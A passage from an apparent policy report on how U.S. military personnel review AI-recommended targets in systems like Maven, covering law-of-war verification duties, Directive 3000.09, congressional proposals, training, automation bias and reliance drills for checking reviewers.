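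The Protocol requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, so an approver can't leave that duty entirely to reviewers. But the approver doesn't have to watch the raw footage. Commanders have always relied on their staff, and the usual legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. By that standard, an approver may rely on a conclusion if there is good reason to trust the process behind it.

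An approver can phone an analyst and ask how they reached a conclusion. A conclusion from software needs to come with an explanation of what the identification is based on, how old the data is, how often the software is wrong in similar conditions, and whether anyone has confirmed the result from a separate source. An approver who had seen that the label on the Minab compound was older than the wall around the school would have had an obvious reason to ask for a new photograph.

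### Does saving time make more checks feasible?

"Feasible" has a fairly settled definition, found in a treaty on incendiary weapons that the United States has ratified. It means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The time available is one of those circumstances, so software that saves time should usually make more checks feasible. If comparing an old satellite image with a new one once took a day and now takes a minute, it is hard to argue that the comparison wasn't feasible for a building that had been on a target list for years.

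The main argument against this is that military considerations also count. A mobile launcher may fire within minutes, and destroying it quickly can save lives, including those of civilians. If an army had to spend all the time the software saved on further checks, it would act no faster than before. This argument is strong for moving targets.

The argument that there was too little time to check carefully is much weaker for fixed targets. A commander who uses the time saved to approve five times as many buildings creates the shortage that later seems to make careful checking impossible. In the Iran war, about 9,000 of the 13,000 targets were not among those General Caine called dynamic, so at least part of the pressure on their reviewers came from the campaign's schedule. There may have been good military reasons for that schedule, such as surprise on the first day, but those reasons would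 need to justify skipping the checks. No court appears to have decided how "feasible" applies to software of this kind, so this argument rests on the word's definition rather than on settled law.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Oliverio reports that it requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. American officials defended this vagueness in a 2018 paper for UN talks, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles leaves no time for a person to approve each shot, so a person exercises judgment in deciding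 when to switch it on.

According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although people often assume it requires one. That analysis predates the 2023 revision, but Garamone (2023) wrote for the Pentagon in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the revision left the core of the directive unchanged.

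The directive probably doesn't cover Maven when Maven only recommends targets. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, though the weapon may help by identifying and ranking possible targets. This definition applies to functions of a weapon system, although it sounds a lot like Maven.

The directive governs how engineers design and test a ranking algorithm built into a missile battery's own computer. It probably doesn't cover the same algorithm when it runs on a server at headquarters and a person reads its list and sends coordinates to the battery, although the crew may fire at the same building for the same reason. The boundary becomes less clear as software like Palantir's connects sensors directly to weapons and leaves only the approval to a person.

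The Pentagon's other policies on responsible AI apply whether or not a system is a weapon, but it has few people to enforce them. An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, found that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

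### Speed and the order to rewrite the directive

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. Oliverio writes that the strategy would redesign military workflows around what AI can now do, as part of a push for faster decisions. The strategy and the directive don't formally conflict, since a redesigned workflow could still leave a commander plenty of room for judgement. But many checks on a target are steps in the existing workflow, and officials who redesign it for speed have to decide which steps to keep.

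On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

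The memorandum mostly supports that reading, although it also requires rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. It makes commanders accountable for obligations that mainly concern Americans' civil liberties, such as free speech and protection from unlawful surveillance. It mentions human oversight only to criticise rivals for neglecting it, and it doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force. The new directive could still keep the old phrase, since the memorandum doesn't call for its removal.

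A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The argument drew unusual attention to the directive, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls relatively obscure. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing over what the revised definitions should be in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 2023 directive still appears to be the latest public version.

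The military has also revised its targeting doctrine, according to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was summarising a Western press report, so it is weak evidence for the exact wording. People initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine reportedly describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The approver would then decide whether to stop an attack rather than whether to start one.

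### Proposals in Congress

Lawmakers proposed several requirements in the summer of 2026. The House and Senate armed services committees each added provisions to their versions of the annual defence bill, on 5 and 10 June. On 17 July, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, two Democrats and a Republican, introduced a separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The table draws on Liang, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* and Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

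| Proposal | Main requirements | Does it cover software that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| House committee's defence bill | The Pentagon must write or revise guidelines, with details largely left to the Pentagon | Yes, including software for target development and choosing weapons |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Human supervision, a way to intervene, records of how systems selected targets, and a store of data on failures and near misses | Unclear, because the framework is built mainly around autonomous weapons |
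| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Human oversight or approval of lethal force, and, at least at first, a check of AI-generated targets against a non-AI source | Yes, for the check on targets |

The House committee's version would close the gap in Directive 3000.09. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be a "big change", which supports the view that the present directive doesn't cover such software. Clark thinks the software needs rules because many people with different expertise check one another in conventional planning, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system weighed the same factors.

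The Senate committee's version is more useful on evidence. A related bill, S. 4682, would require records of operators' actions as well as the machine's data and logic, in enough detail to review an attack afterwards. Such records could show whether an approver opened the evidence. The Senate committee also drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that aims to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). It assigns realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

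Checking a target against a non-AI source is the most concrete duty these proposals would place on a commander. It would help most with the software's own mistakes, such as identifying a water tanker as a launcher. It might not have helped in Minab, where the error was in a record that people had failed to update. A commander could have compared Maven's recommendation with the military's own database, found the same outdated label and satisfied the rule. A better rule would require a recent source that is independent of the data the software used.

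Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI for target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. A fixed rule could remain in force after the problem it addresses is gone. Tying the extra check to the error rate would deal with this, provided that someone measures and reports that rate.

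None of these requirements was law on 8 December, when drafters finished a new text of the whole defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee versions in the table may therefore differ from what Congress enacts.

### International texts on automation bias

The 2023 Political Declaration applies to military AI in general, including systems like Maven. The training provision that Kahn and colleagues quote includes people who approve the use of such systems, so it applies to the person who approves a target. But the declaration is a political commitment rather than a treaty, so no court can force a state that endorses it to provide the training.

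The UN expert group's draft would add a duty to detect and correct the bias, but the group negotiates about lethal autonomous weapons, so a commander who approves each target from a machine's list is mostly outside its subject. Maven is probably outside Directive 3000.09 for much the same reason. An agreement limited to autonomous weapons would leave software that only recommends targets largely to national rules and the general law of war. The group also works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The group's mandate ran up to a review conference planned for November 2026.

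### What does pressing "approve" prove?

Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button doesn't demonstrate control at a 16 September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that can't advance legislation. Oliverio reports her argument that the person who makes the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the machine. She gave Ukraine as an example of AI cutting decision times from hours to minutes, and doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in quickly enough.

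Her conditions are more useful than the presence of a button because an inspector can test them. The log entry would be the same whichever condition was missing. An approver who sees a label but not the image lacks information, and one who has only 20 seconds with the image lacks time. Even with enough information and time, an approver may be unable to challenge the machine if rejecting a target requires a written justification and approving it doesn't, or if a superior has set a quota.

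Joseph Chapa told the hearing that AI built on statistics can fail differently from ordinary software, because a small change in the input can produce a very different output. An approver who has seen the software identify fifty trucks correctly may reasonably expect it to get the next one right, but a little snow or a camouflage net could make it fail. Without knowing when such errors are likely, an approver can make little use of the time and authority to object.

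The argument doesn't show that American approvers lacked any of these things in a particular strike. At the same hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made the more limited claim that compressing the process makes it hard to determine whether anyone exercised real discernment. If she is right, the approval alone doesn't prove that the military exercised control, and critics would need the records to show that it didn't.

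### Control or command

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control". In an influential 2015 account, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre divided this into three requirements: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, they know enough about the target and context to be sure that the attack is lawful, and they are properly trained on a weapon that its makers have tested. These requirements are demanding for someone approving AI-ranked targets, who has to understand each case.

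*Meaningful Human Command*, by the military researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), argues that this is the wrong model because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. The paper starts from mission command, an approach used by many Western armies. A commander states the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and defines the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. In the Australian doctrine the paper uses, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders.

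Under this model, a commander could direct a targeting system by setting its limits. The commander might order it to nominate only rocket launchers within a given area, to use only imagery less than a day old, and to send anything near a school to a lawyer. The commander would then monitor results and change the limits when errors appeared. This has an advantage over approving targets one by one, because many of the most important decisions are made before a reviewer sees any target. In Gaza, the confidence threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths affected far more people than any single reviewer could.

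According to the officers' accounts, commanders in Gaza did much of what this model requires by setting the purpose, the threshold and the acceptable risk, but the person who checked each name added almost nothing. The law of war requires more than this, because the duty to verify applies to each attack and not only to the policy behind it.

Mission command also depends on trust between people. A lieutenant who receives an order that no longer makes sense can notice this, object and later answer for the decision. Hepworth and colleagues accept that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. They write mainly about robots that act in the field, so applying their argument to target lists extends it.

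The two ideas are more compatible than the debate suggests. Command covers how the system is set up and control covers the individual strike, and an approver who has only one can't prevent errors that arise in the other. Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase is closer to the wording of the American directive, and "appropriate" is equally hard to define in both.

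### Anthropic's contract terms

Suppliers can also try to limit how armed forces use their models. Anthropic's model Claude powered Maven's language functions, and the company's Pentagon contract from July 2025 barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang. Anthropic refused to change its terms. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires other Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by mid-2026, CSIS reports.

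Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans threatened basic rights. A company that knows its model's weaknesses can reasonably say what the model isn't fit for, as a crane manufacturer does when it sets a maximum load.

The Pentagon argues that elected governments and the law, not private companies, should set limits on military force. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, also complained that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and couldn't easily switch on other models in classified systems. The June memorandum therefore requires that no company be able to disable or alter a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, make a similar case, though they are promoting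 their own design for replaceable models. They point out that a supplier can change what a commander sees by updating the model or changing which requests it refuses.

The disputed terms would not have changed what people approving targets in Maven had to check. Anthropic's limit on weapons covered fully autonomous ones, and people still made the formal decision to strike when Claude was used in Maven. Under "any lawful use", the limits come from the law of war and Pentagon policy, and the policy that deals most with human judgement probably doesn't apply to software that only makes recommendations.

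## How are users trained, and does training reduce over-reliance?

American policy on decision-support software leaves most of the checking to human judgement, so a lot depends on how the armed services train the people who do it. The courses they have described publicly mostly teach people to operate Maven or build tools in it. Specialists who measure target coordinates or estimate civilian harm have to pass exams and demonstrate their skills under supervision, but their main job isn't to confirm what the target is.

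### The Army puts Maven into its schools

The Army's Combined Arms Command, which oversees much of the service's training and education, trained future Maven instructors from 23 to 27 February 2026. The Iran war began the next day, so the courses those instructors were preparing came too late for anyone who used Maven in the opening strikes. Those users may have learned the system in exercises or from their own commands.

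Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, reports that senior instructors were to develop a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who operate Maven. The Command and General Staff College planned to add Maven to its core curriculum for mid-career officers, and the schools for advanced planners and future commanders would also teach it. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said units were receiving Maven so fast that training had to follow as quickly as possible. Stenson mentions no exam, pass mark or lesson on wrong recommendations, but she was describing plans, and the finished course may include all three.

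*MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (Stenson, 2026) describes a longer course that followed in May. Over five days, instructors from 11 Army training sites learned to bring data into Maven, reshape it and build applications, ending with a capstone project. One participant, who leads a team that writes operations orders, hopes to use AI to reproduce the expertise of more than 250 specialists. Other people will rely on what these graduates build. If an application hides the date of each report, for example, a reviewer may not notice that a record is ten years old.

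The staff college also ran a 48-hour AI elective for 130 students, nearly two-thirds of whom had little or no experience of using AI in operations. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) reports that the students learned how language models work and then built AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for their next units. The instructors compared AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart and to fix when it malfunctions. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because a soldier knows at once when a rifle jams but can't tell that a building has been wrongly labeled just by looking at the label.

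### Marine accounts come before Maven training

The Marine Corps leaves more of the training to individual units. Its *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS* (2025) describes how to get an account. A Marine with access to the secret-level network registers with the imagery agency NGA and requests an account, and someone reviews the request by hand. The announcement doesn't require a course or a test for an account, but it also doesn't explain what the reviewer looks for.

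When the U.S. Marine Corps widened access to Maven in October 2026, it told commands to name a lead for putting the system into use, Vincent reports. The message refers new users to short videos and briefings for an "initial orientation". Units can arrange their own training with support staff or ask NGA or Palantir to send a team, but the Marine Corps warned them to expect heavy demand. Terrill adds that training materials are on a secure website. Neither Vincent nor Terrill reports that the unit lead is responsible for testing users.

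*SI and Data Management Training*, Semper Admin Portal's plain-language guide for Marines, advises them to get access to Maven first because the Palantir training is inside it. Marines therefore can't be required to pass that training before they get an account. They could still be required to pass it for certain jobs within the system, and a local commander may set such a requirement.

Every Marine must also finish a basic AI course by 31 December 2026. The online course takes about 45 minutes, according to Task & Purpose (2026), and a spokesman said it emphasises awareness and practical use rather than technical expertise. Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026) reports that the course aims to familiarise Marines with tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini. That may help someone who reads an AI-drafted intelligence summary, but it does little to prepare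 them to judge whether the object in a yellow box is a launcher.

### What the older specialists have to prove

Training in civilian-harm estimation is very different. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out a five-day course of about 40 hours, including 12 hours of practical work. Students must then score at least 80 per cent on both a practical and a written exam. Anyone who fails either exam gets extra instruction and has to repeat the entire course before trying again.

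A student who passes is "qualified" but may not yet do the work in an operation. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a graduate must also obtain a certificate from the unit by showing, under a certified analyst's supervision, that they can use its tools and make accurate estimates. Analysts who do no estimates for twelve months must certify again. The rules have since changed, most recently in July 2024, so some of these details may be out of date, but the 80 per cent pass mark is still in the 2026 syllabus.

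Similar rules apply to measuring a target's exact coordinates from imagery. Only certified people may do it, and nobody can waive the requirement, according to MOS Roadmap's *0245*, an unofficial guide to Marine Corps jobs. Marines must be imagery analysts before they start. They then receive initial, on-the-job and refresher training, and an NGA-sponsored team certifies the individual and the workplace.

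Students in the estimators' course spend an hour on an automated estimation program, but only after the exams, and they aren't tested on it. The Joint Targeting School attributes this to limits on the software available at different schools. This weakness matters for AI because graduates have shown only that they know the method. That knowledge is a good basis for noticing a strange result, but unless their unit tests them later, they haven't shown that they would notice one when a program produces it.

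### Does wider access bring in people without certificates?

It almost certainly does, but the older rules still apply to people with new accounts. A supply officer who joins Maven still isn't allowed to measure coordinates for a strike or produce an operational estimate of civilian harm. The gap comes earlier, when someone decides that the machine has identified the object correctly.

In 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the opening question of the estimation method to reflect that positive identification is not primarily the estimator's responsibility. They left each combatant command to set its own identification procedures. If a reviewer accepts a water tanker as a launcher, the force will hit the tanker even if certified specialists measure its position precisely and estimate the harm nearby correctly.

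Many reviewers have valuable training as intelligence analysts, but no public document appears to describe a certification for reviewing Maven's output, with a pass mark and an expiry date.

Giving such a certificate to everyone with an account would be wasteful, because much of the training could go to people who use Maven to track fuel and spare parts. The Joint Targeting School aims for no more than 15 students per instructor. At that ratio, an eight-hour course for 50,000 people, roughly the number of users Maven gained between January and September 2026, would take about 3,300 instructor-days. A five-day course would take almost 17,000.

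It would be cheaper to give an account to anyone with a good reason to have one, but have the software let only certified reviewers nominate a detection as a target. Maven can already restrict what people see according to their role, so this should be technically possible.

### What a reviewer needs to be able to do

A user can navigate Maven's menus quickly and still be unable to tell when the system is wrong. Reviewers need at least five skills that have little to do with operating the controls.

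| Skill | Example | How an instructor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where the system fails | Looking harder at detections in snow when the training images came mostly from deserts | Ask which of ten images the software is likely to get wrong |
| Judging the age and source of data | Noticing that the label "barracks" is older than the wall now dividing the site | Ask for the date and origin of each fact in a target folder |
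| Seeking independent evidence | Requesting a new image instead of opening a second database that copied the first | Offer five sources, three of which repeat the same record |
| Stating uncertainty | Writing "large truck, launcher not confirmed" instead of "launcher" | Ask for a probability with each answer and compare it with the results |
| Refusing | Sending a target back although the team is behind schedule | Have an instructor play a commander who wants a quick approval |

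Instructors can score students' estimates of uncertainty quite precisely. If a student gives 50 labels an 80 per cent chance of being right, about 40 should be right. If only 30 are, the student is overconfident, even if their written explanations sound careful.

Students depend partly on others to learn where the system fails. An instructor who doesn't have the current error rates for snow, towns or camouflage can only advise general caution, which doesn't help students much in choosing which folders to open. Whether students reject doubtful targets also depends on their unit. They may learn to do so in class and then stop when a commander complains about the delay.

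The published descriptions of Maven courses contain little about these skills. The staff college's lessons on how models work come closest, since they might help an officer predict when a model will fail. A software course could teach some of these skills at little extra cost by including wrong recommendations in its exercises. If every recommendation in a practice session is correct, students may learn that checking is a waste of time.

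### Does training work?

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but that study didn't test a training course. Kahn and colleagues point out that all cadets study how to work with AI and computing tools, on top of their basic and other military training. Even if this explains the result, it would be evidence for years of education, and an eight-hour course might achieve much less.

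The study also suggests that students saying they are sceptical of AI after a course is weak evidence that they will be sceptical in practice. Cadets were more doubtful than civilians that AI is more accurate than people. Among civilians, those who agreed with that claim outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7. Yet views on AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for other differences. The cadets made so few errors, though, that the researchers could have missed a modest connection.

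Experiments that trained people are more useful here, although the ones below are old and didn't involve military targets. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had people work alone or in pairs with an automated aid. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This is plausible, because a warning to check the machine's advice tells people what to do when advice appears, but doesn't help them find a launcher that the machine failed to mark. Pairs made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone, so adding a colleague wasn't a substitute for training.

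In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the program make a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who hadn't. Participants who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked less. The experiment was small, so it is better evidence that practice with failures increases checking than that it prevents many wrong decisions.

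Both results support putting mistakes into the exercises rather than only describing them in a lecture. Reviewers would also need practice with scenes in which the machine has missed something, since a warning alone didn't reduce those errors. A review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly found that the most effective software designs push people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently.

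### Why a little knowledge may raise reliance

In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey, reliance on AI advice rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. One explanation is that confidence grows faster than skill. After a morning of successful demonstrations, a beginner knows how to use the software and has seen it work, but has seen few of its failures.

An eight-hour course or a 45-minute video could leave people in roughly this position. The evidence is fairly weak, because the rise in the survey was small and the West Point comparison found no clear effect of AI background. Short courses aren't necessarily harmful, but the Army shouldn't assume that a little training is always safer than none. It probably matters more whether the training includes examples of the software being wrong.

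### How skills fade when software does the work

Analysts who spend every day checking the boxes an AI draws around vehicles practise judging those boxes rather than finding vehicles themselves, as they would if they searched raw footage. After a year, they may be slower to find a vehicle the AI has not marked and less sure of their own judgement when the AI is wrong. New recruits who start with the boxes may never learn to search at all.

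In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If the same pattern holds for target reviewers, they would lose judgement before they lost the ability to operate the equipment.

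More recent evidence from medicine suggests that using AI may weaken people's ability to work without it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

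The twelve-month rule for civilian-harm estimators is based on the fact that unused skills decline, but automation can make it ineffective. An analyst who accepts a program's estimate every day may count as in practice even if they haven't worked one out alone for two years. A better rule would require analysts to work through a few cases without the software at regular intervals.

### A trial of an eight-hour course

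The Army could find out fairly cheaply whether a course reduces over-reliance. At each training site, it could randomly assign students to the ordinary eight-hour course or to a version of the same length in which they spend two hours finding the software's mistakes. If the new version were longer, any improvement might be due to the extra time.

Every student would review 40 possible targets before the course, 40 new ones immediately after it and another 40 six months later. In each set, ten recommendations would be wrong, some because of misidentification and others because of outdated records. A few extra scenes would contain a vehicle that the software had missed. Students wouldn't know how many errors to expect, and the people marking their answers wouldn't know which course they had taken.

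The score for a training course has to count the right recommendations that students reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. Suppose a student is tested before and after the course on 40 recommended targets, ten of which are wrong. Before the course, the student accepts four wrong targets and rejects two right ones. Afterwards, the student accepts only two wrong targets but rejects nine right ones. The course has halved the number of wrong targets accepted, but total errors have risen from six to 11. Commanders might prefer that result when the targets are buildings in a town, but not when they are missile launchers about to fire.

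The number of students needed follows from a standard formula:

students per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × [1 + (m − 1)r] ÷ [m × (p₁ − p₂)²]

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong recommendations that the two groups accept, m is the number of wrong recommendations each student sees, and r measures how similar one student's answers are to each other. The 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If students accept 40 per cent of wrong recommendations after the ordinary course and 25 per cent after the new one, with ten wrong recommendations each and r at 0.2, the trial needs about 42 students per group. These rates are invented, and a smaller difference would require many more students.

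Some students will have changed jobs within six months. If a third drop out, the trial should start with about 63 students per group, or 126 in total, which is slightly fewer than the number who took the staff college's AI elective in 2026.

The six-month test matters most, because by then students will have worked with software that is usually right and may have stopped expecting mistakes. The Army should also record how much each student has used Maven since the course and test them on some cases with the software switched off. If heavy users do worse on those cases than they did before the course, and light users don't, the heavy users may be losing the skill they need to check the software.

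## How can commanders tell whether users are really checking targets?

Passing a test six months after a course shows what a reviewer can do when being assessed. A commander also needs to know how the reviewer works at four in the morning with forty target folders waiting. Watching reviewers work won't settle this, because an analyst who is examining an image looks much like one who is just staring at the screen.

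Commanders can find out through a second layer of oversight, in which someone checks the users. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates people who handle single cases from those who watch how a whole system performs. In its example of software that evaluates applicants, the first group can ignore the software and assess an applicant independently, while the second can switch the evaluation off. A supervisor of target reviewers would need similar power to suspend a detector or slow the queue, because otherwise they could only report careless reviewing while it continued.

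### Four conditions for real review

Users can check a target properly only if they have time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse. Commanders can look for a sign of each.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Sign that a supervisor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to look for evidence against the label | Hard cases take longer than easy ones, even when the queue is long |
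| Independent information | A recent source that the machine didn't use | The reviewer opened that source before approving |
| Competence | Knowledge of the target and of how the machine fails | The reviewer catches planted errors without rejecting many good targets |
| Authority to refuse | Freedom to send a target back without a penalty | Reviewers do send targets back, and commanders overrule them only with new evidence |

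*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar requirements and adds that overriding the machine must not harm a reviewer's career in a workplace that measures output. A supervisor can test this by tracking what happens after reviewers refuse a target. If a commander overrules 18 of 20 refusals without new evidence, reviewers will soon stop refusing.

Having more of one condition doesn't make up for lacking another. A skilled reviewer with an hour to spare and full authority will still mistake a clinic for a barracks and approve it if every source on the screen repeats the same outdated record. The signs are also more reliable for detecting a missing condition than for confirming that one is present, because some reviewers will open images without studying them once they know that a supervisor counts opened images.

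### What a rejection rate of 2 per cent can mean

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and reviewers reject 20. The supervisor sees a rejection rate of 2 per cent.

| Situation | Wrong nominations | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate machine, careful reviewers | 25 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Poor machine, careless reviewers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
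| Poor machine, reviewers who reject at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 |

A change in how often reviewers disagree with the AI is also hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 6 per cent to 2 per cent after a software update, the update may have removed errors, or reviewers may have heard that the new version is better and become less careful. Researchers have the same problem. Raees and Papangelis's review excluded studies that counted only how often people agreed with an AI or switched to its answer, because neither figure shows whether following the AI was right.

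The rejection rate is still useful for comparing reviewers who receive folders at random from the same queue. If one reviewer rejects 1 per cent and the others about 6 per cent, a supervisor has reason to check that person's work, though the outlier could be the best reviewer. A minimum rejection rate would be a mistake because tired reviewers could meet it by rejecting targets at random.

### Seeded errors and reliance drills

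A supervisor can use seeded errors to find out why a rejection rate is low. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes making them a routine exercise, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. In a reliance drill, an investigator deliberately makes an AI's advice worse and records whether the user notices, and a user who rejects the bad advice passes.

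Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A missed error therefore doesn't prove over-reliance, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the machine. To check, a supervisor can give some reviewers the same folder without the machine's label. If 90 per cent of them recognise a water tanker, but only 60 per cent of the reviewers who see it labelled "launcher" do, the label accounts for 30 percentage points of the second group's 40 per cent error rate.

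For target reviewers, a drill could run as follows:

1. Choose the faults. Hunter and colleagues advise against mistakes that are too obvious or too trivial, and for military drills they suggest a range of severity. The set should include wrong labels, outdated records and vehicles that the software failed to mark, along with plenty of correct recommendations.
2. Run the drill where nobody can strike anything. Hunter and colleagues rule out live operations for military drills and recommend a dedicated training environment, with long sessions that test sustained attention. The training copy should have no link to weapons, and one person should keep a list of the planted errors so that none of them ends up in a real database.
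3. Measure detection. Supervisors should count the errors that reviewers caught and missed, the good targets they rejected, and the sources they opened.
4. Debrief the reviewers. Some may become anxious about being tricked, or so suspicious that they reject sound advice.
5. Correct the procedure. Hunter and colleagues would start with a warning to the individual and move on to a course if the problem continues. When many people fail in the same way, they suggest changing the procedure, for example by adding a checklist. If eight of ten reviewers miss the same outdated record, putting its date on the screen will probably do more than eight warnings.

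Keeping drills out of live operations is right, but it makes them less realistic, because reviewers know they are in an exercise. A high rate of planted errors can also make reviewers more careful than usual, since people look harder when one folder in ten is wrong than when one in fifty is. At one in fifty, a drill with 50 planted errors needs 2,500 folders, which would take one reviewer 50 full shifts at 50 folders per shift.

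Nobody appears to have shown that such drills reduce over-reliance among target reviewers. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results.

### How to read a score of 40 out of 50

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 errors planted in a drill. Their catch rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent, so a commander who requires 75 per cent can't tell whether they meet that standard. If they caught 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 74 to 85 per cent, which still includes 75.

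Even these intervals assume that the errors are independent tests. If five reviewers saw ten errors each, one careless person could produce most of the misses. If each person's answers are as similar to one another as they were in the trial of an eight-hour course (r = 0.2), the 50 errors carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 57 to 92 per cent. Spreading the errors over many reviewers is better than giving a few people a long test.

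The total score can also hide a serious weakness. Reviewers who caught all 30 wrong labels but only 10 of 20 outdated records would still score 80 per cent.

A catch rate makes the rejection rate much more informative. If *c* is the catch rate:

wrong targets approved = wrong targets rejected × (1 − c) ÷ c

If reviewers correctly reject 20 targets and catch 80 per cent of errors, they have probably wrongly approved about five others. At a catch rate of 20 per cent, the same 20 rejections imply 80 wrong approvals. The drill's interval of 67 to 89 per cent gives an estimate of about three to ten. These estimates hold only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and if someone has confirmed that the 20 rejections were right.

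### Random audits

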